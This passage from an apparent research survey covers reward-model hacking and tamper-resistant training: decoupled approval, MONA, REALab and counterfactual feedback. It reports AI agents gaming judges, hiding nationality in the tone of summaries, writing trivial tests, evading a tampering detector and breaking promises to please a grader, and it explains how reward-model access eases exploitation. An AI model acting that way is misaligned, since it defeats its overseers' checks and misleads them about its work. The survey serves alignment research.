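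The researchers trained a small language model on math problems, with a judge as the only source of reward and a separate answer checker to detect exploitation. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of bad response to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the kind the judge accepted most often.

A more accurate judge could be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a standard test, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the particular bad responses that the policies produced.

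Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, like the one used for the robot arm, compares responses in groups of eight. A bad response has a standardized advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if it is one of six. An exploit therefore affects training most on problems the policy rarely solves without one, which are also the problems where people may find it hardest to check the judge.

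These results depended on the researchers planting the bad responses in the policies' earlier training data. Policies without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure predicts only which flaw a policy exploits first. In some runs, the first bad response was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often.

### Does query access make gaming easier?

Query access can make a reward model easier to game because the agent can find errors without acting on them. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the unprepared policy produced any of the 14 kinds of bad response only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Even if a judge accepted all of these, the policy would collect about 0.03 such rewards per step. Each exploited pattern had collected at least 234 rewards before exploitation set in, which would take more than 8,000 steps at the unprepared policy's initial rate.

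A planner that can query the reward model could test a response it would almost never produce by chance, find that the model overrates it, and use it in its first real action. At 0.015 seconds per query, the speed reported earlier for an ordinary reward model, the planner could check a million inputs in about four hours. People watching only the agent's actions would see no failed attempts, although a log of its queries might reveal the search.

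An agent that receives only a scalar reward, meaning one number for each outcome it produces, could train its own reward predictor and search for plans that the predictor rates highly. But the predictor's errors would differ from the reward model's. Some of the plans it overrated would receive low scores when the agent tried them, and the agent could learn from those scores. Direct queries remove this mismatch because, if the agent predicts the outcome correctly, the score it finds while planning is the same one the reward model gives that outcome.

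Direct queries keep the agent from learning that tampering is rewarded, but they also give the planner a more exact target to exploit, which is a drawback of the tamper-avoiding design.

The amount of access also matters.

| Access to the reward model | How it affects gaming |
|---|---|
| Scores only for outcomes the agent produces | The agent must encounter an error before it can exploit it |
| Scores for any input | The agent can search for errors before acting |
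| Permission to read the weights | The agent can calculate which changes to an input raise the score, and can run a private copy |
| Permission to change the weights | The agent can also tamper with the function |

Suppose the input is an image with 10,000 adjustable values. An agent that has only the reward model's scores could need about 10,000 queries to estimate how a small change to each value affects the score. If it also has the model's weights, it can calculate all these effects in one backward pass through the network. It can also keep doing this on a private copy if the designer limits or records its queries.

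An agent that reads the reward model's weights may find inputs that the model overrates, but it can't necessarily produce them. A robot still has to create the overrated scene through its actions, and many high-scoring images may correspond to no possible scene. A better planner can produce more of the overrated inputs. Even if current-reward optimization removes the agent's reason to change the weights, the agent may still have a reason to read them.

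Keeping the reward model's weights secret gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues trained policies on scores from small judges, and the policies learned responses that also misled larger judges. A designer could make the scores less precise or limit the number of queries, but a current-reward agent needs enough scores, at sufficient precision, to compare its plans.

Agents can also use other information about a scorer instead of searching for outputs that score well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes some early tests in which agents had access to stored results from previous evaluations. The agents found the expected answers there and repeated them, without needing access to the judge's weights.

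### Models that reason about their scoring

A language model may also form beliefs about how it will be scored, even if it cannot query the scorer. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI, examined the written reasoning of o3, a reasoning model, during a stage of training before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about rewards, tests and oversight that the task had not mentioned. In one group of tests, the share of responses that mentioned a possible alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

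This reasoning did not necessarily lead to exploitation. OpenAI found that successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, and that the model sometimes guessed wrong about what would earn reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks and company leaders want honesty. The other was trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and company leaders want tasks completed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise.

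For a late version of o3 without safety training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across a wider set of coding tasks, the models also became more likely, as training continued, to do what the grader supposedly rewards, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

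The method cannot rule out every difference between the two sets of documents, and its results may not extend beyond the tasks tested. The documents described an automated code grader, not a reward model trained on human judgments. Still, the results suggest that a policy can use its beliefs about a scorer to choose actions. These beliefs work somewhat like inaccurate query access.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to obtain information about hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted an evaluation's scorer, not a learned reward model.

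### A trained policy need not pursue reward

The argument about reward model hacking assumes that the agent tries to maximize the model's score. Training with rewards strengthens behaviour that receives high scores, but the resulting policy may have no representation of the reward model and no goal of increasing its output.

In a comment quoted by harry in *harry s shortform*, alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that a model that cheats on coding tests may be trying to pass them, but not "in order to make the reward signal come out high". On this view, an agent may develop other goals early in training and have no reason to abandon them when it later discovers a way to get more reward.

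*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes flexible reward-pursuit from trained reflexes. A model acting on reflex might keep claiming success because this earned rewards in training, even after a user makes clear that they dislike it, whereas a model flexibly pursuing approval should stop. The author accepts that models sometimes adapt to their beliefs about a grader, but argues that this need not explain their behaviour in ordinary use. Critics in the discussion respond that reward hacking is also fairly common in everyday coding.

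There is also evidence that policies can be slow to find exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on coding tasks learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly told to look for hacks. Those experiments used programs to check code, so learned judges might give different results.

Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward, but their results show that some models respond to beliefs about the grader, so neither description fits every policy. A policy that only repeats rewarded behaviour can still exploit a learned judge, as the planted responses did, but only if it first produces that behaviour.

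A current-reward agent does not have this limitation. Its designer built it to search for high scores, whereas it is an open empirical question whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking policies.

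## Does decoupled approval still work with a learned approval model?

Under decoupled approval, an agent gains nothing by tampering as long as the tampering changes every action's reported score by the same amount, even when a learned model supplies the scores. But the method does not correct the model's mistakes, so if the model scores tampering too highly, the agent will learn to tamper.

Decoupled approval needs narrower query access than current-reward optimization does. The agent asks only about actions it could take in its present state, never about predicted states many steps ahead. But each query is harder to answer, because approval covers an action's long-term consequences, which the approver has to predict for the agent.

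### One action to take and another to judge

An agent that can learn about a tampering action only by taking it never receives honest feedback about that action.

One remedy is for the agent to describe each action to a person and wait for a score before acting. An action cannot affect a score that has already arrived, but someone would have to answer at every step while the agent waits. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical and obtain a similar effect as follows:

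1. In state s, the agent samples an action a and a query k from the same policy, independently of each other.
2. It takes action a.
3. It receives approval for k, which a may have corrupted.
4. It updates its policy using k and the reported approval. It learns nothing from a.

Approval already includes later consequences, so the agent maximizes only the next score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm does this if the designer sets the discount γ to 0. The policy-gradient update is

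θ ← θ + α × d × ∇log π(k | s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and d is the reported approval. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) points in the direction that makes k more probable, so a high score for k makes the agent choose it more often. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary learning from approval, called coupled learning here.

Counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that never train on an answer a person has read, use a similar separation.

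### Why an equal offset cancels

The proof uses a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) developed in *REALab* to describe tampering. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the states, the actions, how actions change the state, and the rewards. The corrupt-feedback version adds a set of queries, a set of possible answers and a corruption function. The approver's true answer to query k in state s is δ(s, k), but the agent sees it only after the corruption function has altered it, in a way that may depend on the next state s′. The true reward is used only to evaluate the agent.

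No method can learn under every possible corruption, so Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds an offset b(s′), which may depend on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. The average update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because the agent sampled a and k independently. The next state depends on a, so it carries no information about k. The second factor in that product is

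Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.

Suppose an honest action deserves an approval of 1.0 and a tampering action deserves 0.2, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the approver reports. The policy chooses each action half the time, and its one parameter is the log-odds of tampering. Each update then adds half the reported score to this parameter if the query is about tampering, and subtracts half if it is about the honest action.

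| Action taken | Query | Reported approval | Change in log-odds of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11.0 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10.2 | +5.1 |

Coupled learning uses only the rows where the action and query match, so it compares a report of 1.0 for honesty with 10.2 for tampering. Its average update is +2.3, towards tampering. Decoupled learning uses all four rows. The average report is then 6.0 for honesty and 5.2 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 0.8, and the average update is −0.2, towards honesty.

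The offset cancels only on average. Individual updates here are as large as 5.5, so the agent would need about 1,400 of them to reduce the standard error to half the size of the average update.

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They counted a run as successful if the agent earned more than 80% of the approver's own return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 environments and coupled ones in 35%.

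### What a learned model's error adds

A learned approval model outputs δ(s, k) + e(s, k), where e is its error. The average update then contains an extra term:

E[e(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)].

The error depends on the query, so this term does not split into a product as the offset term did. Written as a sum, it is

Σ π(k | s) e(s, k) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ e(s, k) ∇π(k | s) = ∇(average error under the policy).

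The policy's average error rises fastest in this direction, so training pushes the policy towards the actions the model overrates most, as well as those that deserve approval.

If the model overrates tampering by 1.0 in the example, it scores tampering at 1.2 and honesty at 1.0. The average update changes from −0.2 to +0.05, so the agent learns to tamper. Decoupling preserves the difference between the model's scores, but that difference now has the wrong sign. The honest action scores higher only if the model overrates tampering by less than 0.8 relative to honesty.

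A decoupled agent only needs the right differences in approval between actions in the same state, so an error that is the same for every action in that state cancels. The constants that human comparisons leave undetermined therefore do not affect the agent.

These differences can be hard to learn because approval covers the rest of the episode. In an apple-collecting task that Uesato and colleagues used, a good episode returned about 15 and a small apple was worth 1. If the model misjudged one action by 10% of the episode's return, the error would be about 1.5, which is more than the value of a small apple.

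### Corruption that favours its own query

Uesato and colleagues consider their offset assumption too strong for many real settings. They give the example of self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the reported approval only for queries about themselves. An assistant might persuade its user that one service is excellent without changing the user's opinion of anything else.

Suppose tampering adds 10 to the approval returned only when the query is also about tampering, and the policy tampers with probability p. Queries about honesty always return 1.0, while queries about tampering return 0.2 + 10p on average, so tampering looks better once p exceeds 0.08. Below that, the agent learns to tamper even less, because it rarely tampers and asks about tampering in the same step. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work if the policy rarely selects self-aggrandizing actions, but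 they leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

A model's built-in error has no such threshold. If the model gives tampering a score of 1.2, every query about tampering returns 1.2, even if the agent has never tampered. Starting from a well-behaved policy therefore protects against self-aggrandizing actions but not against this kind of error.

Tampering with a neural network may also break the offset assumption. If the agent alters the network's weights or covers the camera that supplies its input, the scores for different actions will probably change by different amounts. Even an equal offset becomes unequal if the score has an upper limit. With a limit of 10, both queries in the example return 10 whenever the agent tampers. If the agent tampers half the time, the average reports are 5.5 for honesty and 5.1 for tampering. The order is still correct, but the difference is only 0.4, and it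 falls to zero if the agent always tampers.

### How pooled feedback can create the error

Even with an equal offset, fitting a model to the reports can produce a query-dependent error. Uesato and colleagues found this problem in a decoupled version of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's approval.

The action and query are independent at any one moment, but both come from a policy that changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more often and asks about it more often. Over the whole run, queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated reports.

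Suppose developers train an approval model on reports from two equally long phases. The agent tampers 10% of the time in the early phase and 90% in the late one. The true approvals are still 1.0 and 0.2, and tampering adds 10 to every report.

| Reports used | Average for honesty | Average for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Early phase | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Late phase | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Both phases pooled | 2.8 | 8.4 |

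Honesty scores 0.8 higher than tampering in each phase. A model fitted to the pooled reports would still rate tampering 5.6 higher, because most queries about tampering come from the late phase, when nearly all reports were inflated.

Weighting each report in inverse proportion to the probability of its query at the time changes the pooled averages to 6.0 and 5.2, which restores the correct difference. In a two-action test with 100 runs per method, Q-learning with this correction favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15% of runs, and coupled Q-learning never did. Developers who train an approval model on logged feedback would need to record the query probabilities or find another way to separate the phases.

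### The apple-collecting experiment

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built, has no protected reward channel. It stores feedback in registers, which are objects in the agent's 3D world. A typical register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. An agent that moves the offset block corrupts the next reading, and one that moves the base block corrupts all later readings as well.

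In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a locked door, which the agent can open by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reported feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

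| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded, trained on protected true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

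The non-embedded agent is a baseline for accidental tampering, because moving the blocks could not increase the rewards it learned from. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing agents with this kind of baseline because they say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to keep the feedback mechanism intact. Decoupled policy gradients moved the blocks at the same rate as the non-embedded agent.

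Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and the short horizon. The coupled approval agents mostly gathered apples. They picked up and carried a register when their route took them next to one, but they did not go out of their way to reach one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

The results are averages over two seeds, measured on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for the standard agents, so the reduction from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to show that decoupling improved performance.

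### The approver had already learned the true rewards

The approver in this experiment was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues took from the non-embedded agent. This gave the approver an unusual advantage, because that agent had trained on the true rewards in a version of the task without tampering. For each query, the approver returned the network's estimate of the action's long-term value, minus the average estimate for all available actions.

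The experiment therefore shows that decoupling works with a neural network as approver when that network is accurate. It provides little evidence about a model trained on sparse human labels. The approver was also tampering-agnostic, meaning it was not designed to penalize tampering. This makes the experiment a demanding test of decoupling, but the network's training was not particularly likely to make it overrate moving a register, since doing so earned no reward.

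The agent's observations reached the approver directly instead of through registers, so the experiment tested corruption of the approver's answers but not of its input channel.

People could not have answered all the approval queries in this experiment. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a query at each step. If a person took three to five seconds per answer, as in Christiano and colleagues' comparisons, answering one agent's queries would take 10 to 16 years of continuous work. Uesato and colleagues point out that other approval-based methods have learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those methods did not address tampering, but their results suggest that approval can require far fewer labels than this experiment used.

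Decoupling may make labels harder to give, because people have to imagine the consequences of the queried action, whereas they can watch what happens after the action taken. People would find it easier to judge a robot's choice of destination than its individual motor commands, so larger actions might produce better labels. However, a single large action could include an entire sequence of tampering.

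In a second REALab task, agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones, and this time the researchers trained the approver to penalize tampering. The coupled approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes and the decoupled ones in 1% to 3%, compared with 68% for the standard agent. Decoupling made no measurable improvement when the approver recognized tampering.

### A detector that failed under training

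The learned tampering detector gives more direct evidence of what happens when an agent trains against an imperfect network. Uesato and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of tampering and ordinary behaviour, then tested it on a standard agent that was not in the training data. It caught every episode with tampering.

When the detector's output served as a penalty, however, the agent learned to evade the detector. The system ended an episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. Instead of carrying one block of a register to its target position, the agent spun between the register's two blocks and moved each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff, and its overall tampering rate was 84%.

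This agent used standard reinforcement learning with a long horizon and no decoupling, so the result does not show that a decoupled agent would find the same loophole. But the detector, like the robot reward models, was almost perfectly accurate on existing behaviour and failed once an agent was trained against it. Decoupling would have helped in one respect, because a slow, undetected movement that added the same amount to every report would have earned the agent nothing.

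### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply approval to language models as well as gridworlds. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the approver's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent receives no credit for rewards that arrive later.

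MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. For example, an agent might weaken a test in one step and exploit it in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step, so it teaches the agent to prepare the hack. Under MONA, the preparation is rewarded only if the approver rates it highly at the time. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

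Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action the agent takes. If that action can immediately inflate its own score, MONA has the same problem as the coupled agents that tampered when they were beside a register. To limit this, the approver must base its judgment of the action on what it predicts, not on what it later observes.

The theory again depends on accurate approval. If approval equals the future return that the best policy would obtain after the action, MONA produces an optimal policy. If approval equals the future return that a human expert would obtain, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If a learned model's scores are off by at most ε, the loss over m steps is at most 2mε, as for a planning agent, but here ε bounds the error in an estimate of the entire future return.

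### Language models as approvers

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In two of them, the agent and the model that provided approval were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the coding environment, the agent writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. A frozen copy of Gemini scores each test for validity and correctness but not for whether the tests cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

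In the loan environment, the agent summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. Gemini penalizes any reference to nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing some applicants more negatively than others. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but did not affect the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

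These approvers were incomplete, but not in ways that raised the hack's score. The approver in the coding environment didn't check coverage, so there was no reason for it to score ten easy tests higher than ten varied ones. If it had scored easy tests higher, MONA would have taught the agent to write them. The results show that MONA can tolerate an approver that misses part of a multi-step hack, but not that it can tolerate one that scores the hack's first step above the alternatives.

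The loan monitor also mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still concealed nationality in its tone, probably because the underlying model already tended not to mention it.

### When the approver depends on outcomes

In a further loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Farquhar and colleagues describe this setup as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write negative summaries that led the frozen model to reject the right applicants. The frozen model could not adapt to the agent, but the agent could still learn how the frozen model responded.

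They rank ways of constructing approval in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the approver scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the approver complete the task | Rejects good plans that the approver could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent continues | Rejects good plans that the approver does not understand |
| Relies on a more capable predictor | The predictor may expect a hack to succeed and rate its first step highly |
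| Completes the task itself in a simulator or the real environment | The agent can nudge the approver into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulator | The agent can learn most hacks that work there |
| Observes the real outcome | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

A learned approval model's place in this table depends on its labels. A model trained on people's judgments of proposed actions is closest to the second row. A model trained to predict the final reward from logged episodes is closer to the bottom, since it can learn that the first step of a hack usually leads to high reward. Developers may be tempted to use such labels because they are cheap and automatic.

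### Noisy and learned approval in a gridworld

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated ideal approval from a policy that pushes in only one box, then added random noise to the approval. More noise made an agent with a one-step horizon less likely to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon, but they identified that horizon by measuring the hacking directly. With very noisy approval, a one-step agent hacked more than an agent with no approval.

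A learned model's errors are also likely to be harder to tolerate than random noise. Suppose a hack requires four steps, and the agent will take each one only if the approver overrates it. If the approver has an independent 10% chance of overrating each step, the chance that it overrates all four is 1 in 10,000. But a learned model may overrate all four for the same reason, in which case the chance could be close to 10%.

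Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced ideal approval with learned approval. He trained one classifier to estimate the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability that it was part of a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. He took the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and ideal approval from the original researchers' released data.

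| Training | Approximate steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,500 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it failed to do the intended task about 88% of the time. Heath attributes these failures to too little training, and none of his learned approvers brought back frequent hacking. But an agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn a longer hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also had labelled examples of the hack, which designers would not have for a hack they did not anticipate.

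### Hacks that take only one step

Neither method removes the reward for a single action that the approver overrates. In the coding environment, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would not prevent this, nor would it prevent a chatbot from agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges gave high scores to single responses in which policies avoided the task and argued that this was appropriate. A decoupled agent that queried the same judges about such a response would receive the same high score.

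Designers can make steps smaller so that the approver can evaluate each one more accurately. But smaller steps spread more hacks over several steps, and MONA discourages multi-step hacks only if the approver doesn't overrate the individual steps. Smaller steps also rule out more good plans whose value the approver cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. Because MONA can rule out such plans, they propose it for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate reliably, and do not recommend it for current ones.

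## Should the reward model be frozen, retrained or trained on counterfactual feedback?

An agent can't influence a frozen reward model through new feedback, but the model becomes less reliable as the agent reaches states unlike the model's training data. Retraining keeps the model up to date but lets the agent influence its future rewards through the feedback it receives. Counterfactual feedback is the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed policy. Training on it removes the incentive to exploit that influence, but it covers only the states that the fixed policy would visit.

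*CoRe* (2026), a paper on training video generators, argues against freezing the reward model. It argues that the main problem is the lack of feedback in the unfamiliar regions that optimization creates, rather than the reward model's inaccuracy. Training the reward model better before freezing it would not supply that feedback.

### How an agent gains by misleading its judge

In what Everitt and Hutter call online reward modelling, people keep giving feedback while the agent acts. At each time step t, the reward model RM turns all the feedback so far, D₁ to Dₜ, into new settings for the reward function:

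Θₜ = RM(D₁, …, Dₜ).

A naive reward model treats feedback as accurate, so an agent can raise its reward either by changing the world or by changing the feedback. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical examples, an AI that runs a city learns residents' preferences through a web form. It discovers that it can submit the form itself and soon uses it to approve everything it does, including submitting the form.

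They also work through a small version of the expert-and-fool gridworld. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. The agent can gather a rock, which always succeeds, or look for a diamond, which succeeds a quarter of the time. It can also ask the fool, who in this version always answers "rock". Under online reward modelling, an item earns a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback.

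| How the agent scores its plans | Look for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then gather a rock |
|---|---|---|
| With the latest feedback at the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| With today's reward model | 0.5 | 0 |
| With a Bayesian estimate of what the user wants | 0.5 | 0 |
| With the feedback a safe policy would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard agent asks the fool. The other three look for diamonds, but in this example they have everything they need: correct initial feedback, the knowledge that the fool's answers are worthless, and a safe policy that never visits him.

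### Ignoring future updates

A TI-unaware agent scores its plans with the current reward model, as if new feedback would never change it. People can keep retraining the model, and the agent has no incentive to tamper with their feedback as long as rewards are private and state-based. This is probably the easiest of the three methods to build because it needs only an environment model and a reward model.

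The agent may still receive bad feedback by accident. In the gridworld, it might wander at random until it meets either the expert or the fool. The expert is easier to reach, so the agent usually ends up with the right objective. Everitt and Hutter advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

The agent might also cut off feedback as a side effect, if its best-scoring plan happens to wall off the expert. Everitt and Hutter conclude that training the reward model must take priority over training the policy, so that the model always gives low scores to plans that remove people's control. This is hard for a learned model, because few of its training comparisons are likely to include such plans. One proposal, recursive reward modelling, uses previously trained agents to help people evaluate the new one.

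### Inferring what the user wants

A Bayesian agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. The designer supplies a prior, which gives the initial probability of each possible reward function, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback for a given reward function and state. To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback that would follow, updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, and scores the states with the updated estimate of the reward function.

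Such an agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a direction of its choosing. Averaged over the feedback it might receive,

expected future probability of a reward function = its present probability.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants rocks. If it asks the expert, that probability is equally likely to become 100% or 0%, so the average is still 50%. If it asks the fool, whose answer is always the same, the probability stays at 50%. The agent has a reason to ask the expert but no reason to prefer the fool.

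This has some advantages over ignoring updates. The agent has an incentive to keep the feedback channel working, and it may put off irreversible actions because it expects to learn more. The incentive to seek information can also cause harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains why an unchanged average is not enough. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent can steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. An unriggable process may still allow some manipulation. Suppose the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds and, independently, rocks or diamonds are equally likely to be nearby. Before it knows which is nearby, the agent must either ask what the user prefers or persuade the user to want whatever is nearby. Both options lead to a reward for rocks half the time,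 but persuasion guarantees that the rewarded item is nearby and so easier to get.

In an uninfluenceable process, the learned reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control. This rules out the persuasion strategy and makes learning resemble Bayesian updating.

The difficulty is in specifying the likelihood, which describes how feedback relates to the intended reward. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer must specify it, including for feedback the agent has tampered with. Suppose the likelihood wrongly treats the expert and the fool as equally reliable, with each answer having an independent 90% chance of being right. After the expert says "diamond", the agent is 90% confident that the user wants diamonds. If the fool then says "rock", this falls to 50%, and a second "rock"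 makes the agent 90% confident that the user wants rocks. The agent reaches this wrong conclusion even though it has no incentive to deceive itself.

Ordinary reward models have a similar flaw. The Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the probability of each human choice for a given pair of rewards. But it has no input for what the agent did to the person beforehand, so a choice made under pressure counts as much as any other. A better likelihood would have to describe how manipulation changes people's choices, including forms no one has yet seen. Because designers may get this wrong, Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent ignore future changes to its likelihood, so that it doesn't resist corrections.

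### Feedback under a safe policy

A counterfactual agent scores its plans with the reward function that people's feedback would have produced under a fixed, safe policy. For each plan, it does the following:

1. It predicts the states and feedback that the plan would produce.
2. It uses these, along with its past experience, to estimate what the user wants.
3. It predicts the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy instead.
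4. It trains a reward model on this predicted feedback.
5. It scores the plan's states with that reward model.

In the gridworld, the safe policy stays in the left half of the map, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. The agent may know exactly what the fool would say, but the fool's answer does not affect the score.

If rewards are private and state-based and reward functions reveal nothing about how the environment works, the agent's only incentive to influence real feedback is to make it more informative about the counterfactual feedback. The reward model can take the counterfactual feedback at face value as long as the safe policy really doesn't manipulate anyone.

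To train on counterfactual feedback, the agent needs a causal model of the user that predicts how they would have responded to different behaviour, rather than a likelihood for tampered feedback. Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent can learn this model from experience if the user's responses follow the same stable mechanisms in the actual and counterfactual cases. Designers could also test the model's predictions by occasionally running the safe policy, whereas nobody can observe the intended reward function directly.

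The next step is harder than it looks in the gridworld, where the expert reports one value for diamonds and one for rocks, and those two numbers determine the reward for every possible grid. A reward model trained on comparisons of video clips learns much less from the same safe policy. The goal area is in the right half of the map, so clips from the left half never show a diamond or a rock inside it. Even if the people comparing the clips are completely honest, the network would have to guess the score of every state that matters.

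A bolder safe policy would help only partly. If it spends 1% of its time in states with a diamond in the goal area, and the agent plans to spend nearly all its time in such states, the coverage number C is about 100 at best. An average training error of 0.01 could then become an error of 1, the full value of a diamond. Everitt and Hutter suggest training the safe policy in an isolated simulation, to reasonable but perhaps subhuman competence. Limiting its competence makes manipulation less likely, so the feedback is more trustworthy. But it also keeps the policy out of states that only a more capable agent could reach, so more of the agent's reward queries fall outside the training distribution.

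Corrections also have less effect on a counterfactual reward model. If the agent builds an arrangement that the model overrates, people can object, and an ordinary retrained model would learn from the objection. But under the safe policy, people would never have seen the arrangement, so their objection affects the counterfactual model only if it changes the agent's predictions about what they would have said in the states that the safe policy visits.

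To improve coverage, the agent could follow the safe policy while people judge simulated clips of more ambitious behaviour. The agent would not have influenced these people, but judging hypothetical outcomes would introduce errors.

### Answers that nobody reads

A question-answering system can use real events in place of a counterfactual model. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a system that occasionally hides its answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic judge waits for the outcome and rewards the system according to the answer's accuracy. Otherwise, the system receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

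If F is the quantity to predict and o is the answer, the reward could be

reward = −(F − o)² if an erasure occurs, and 0 otherwise.

The best prediction is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction. The system can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the prediction.

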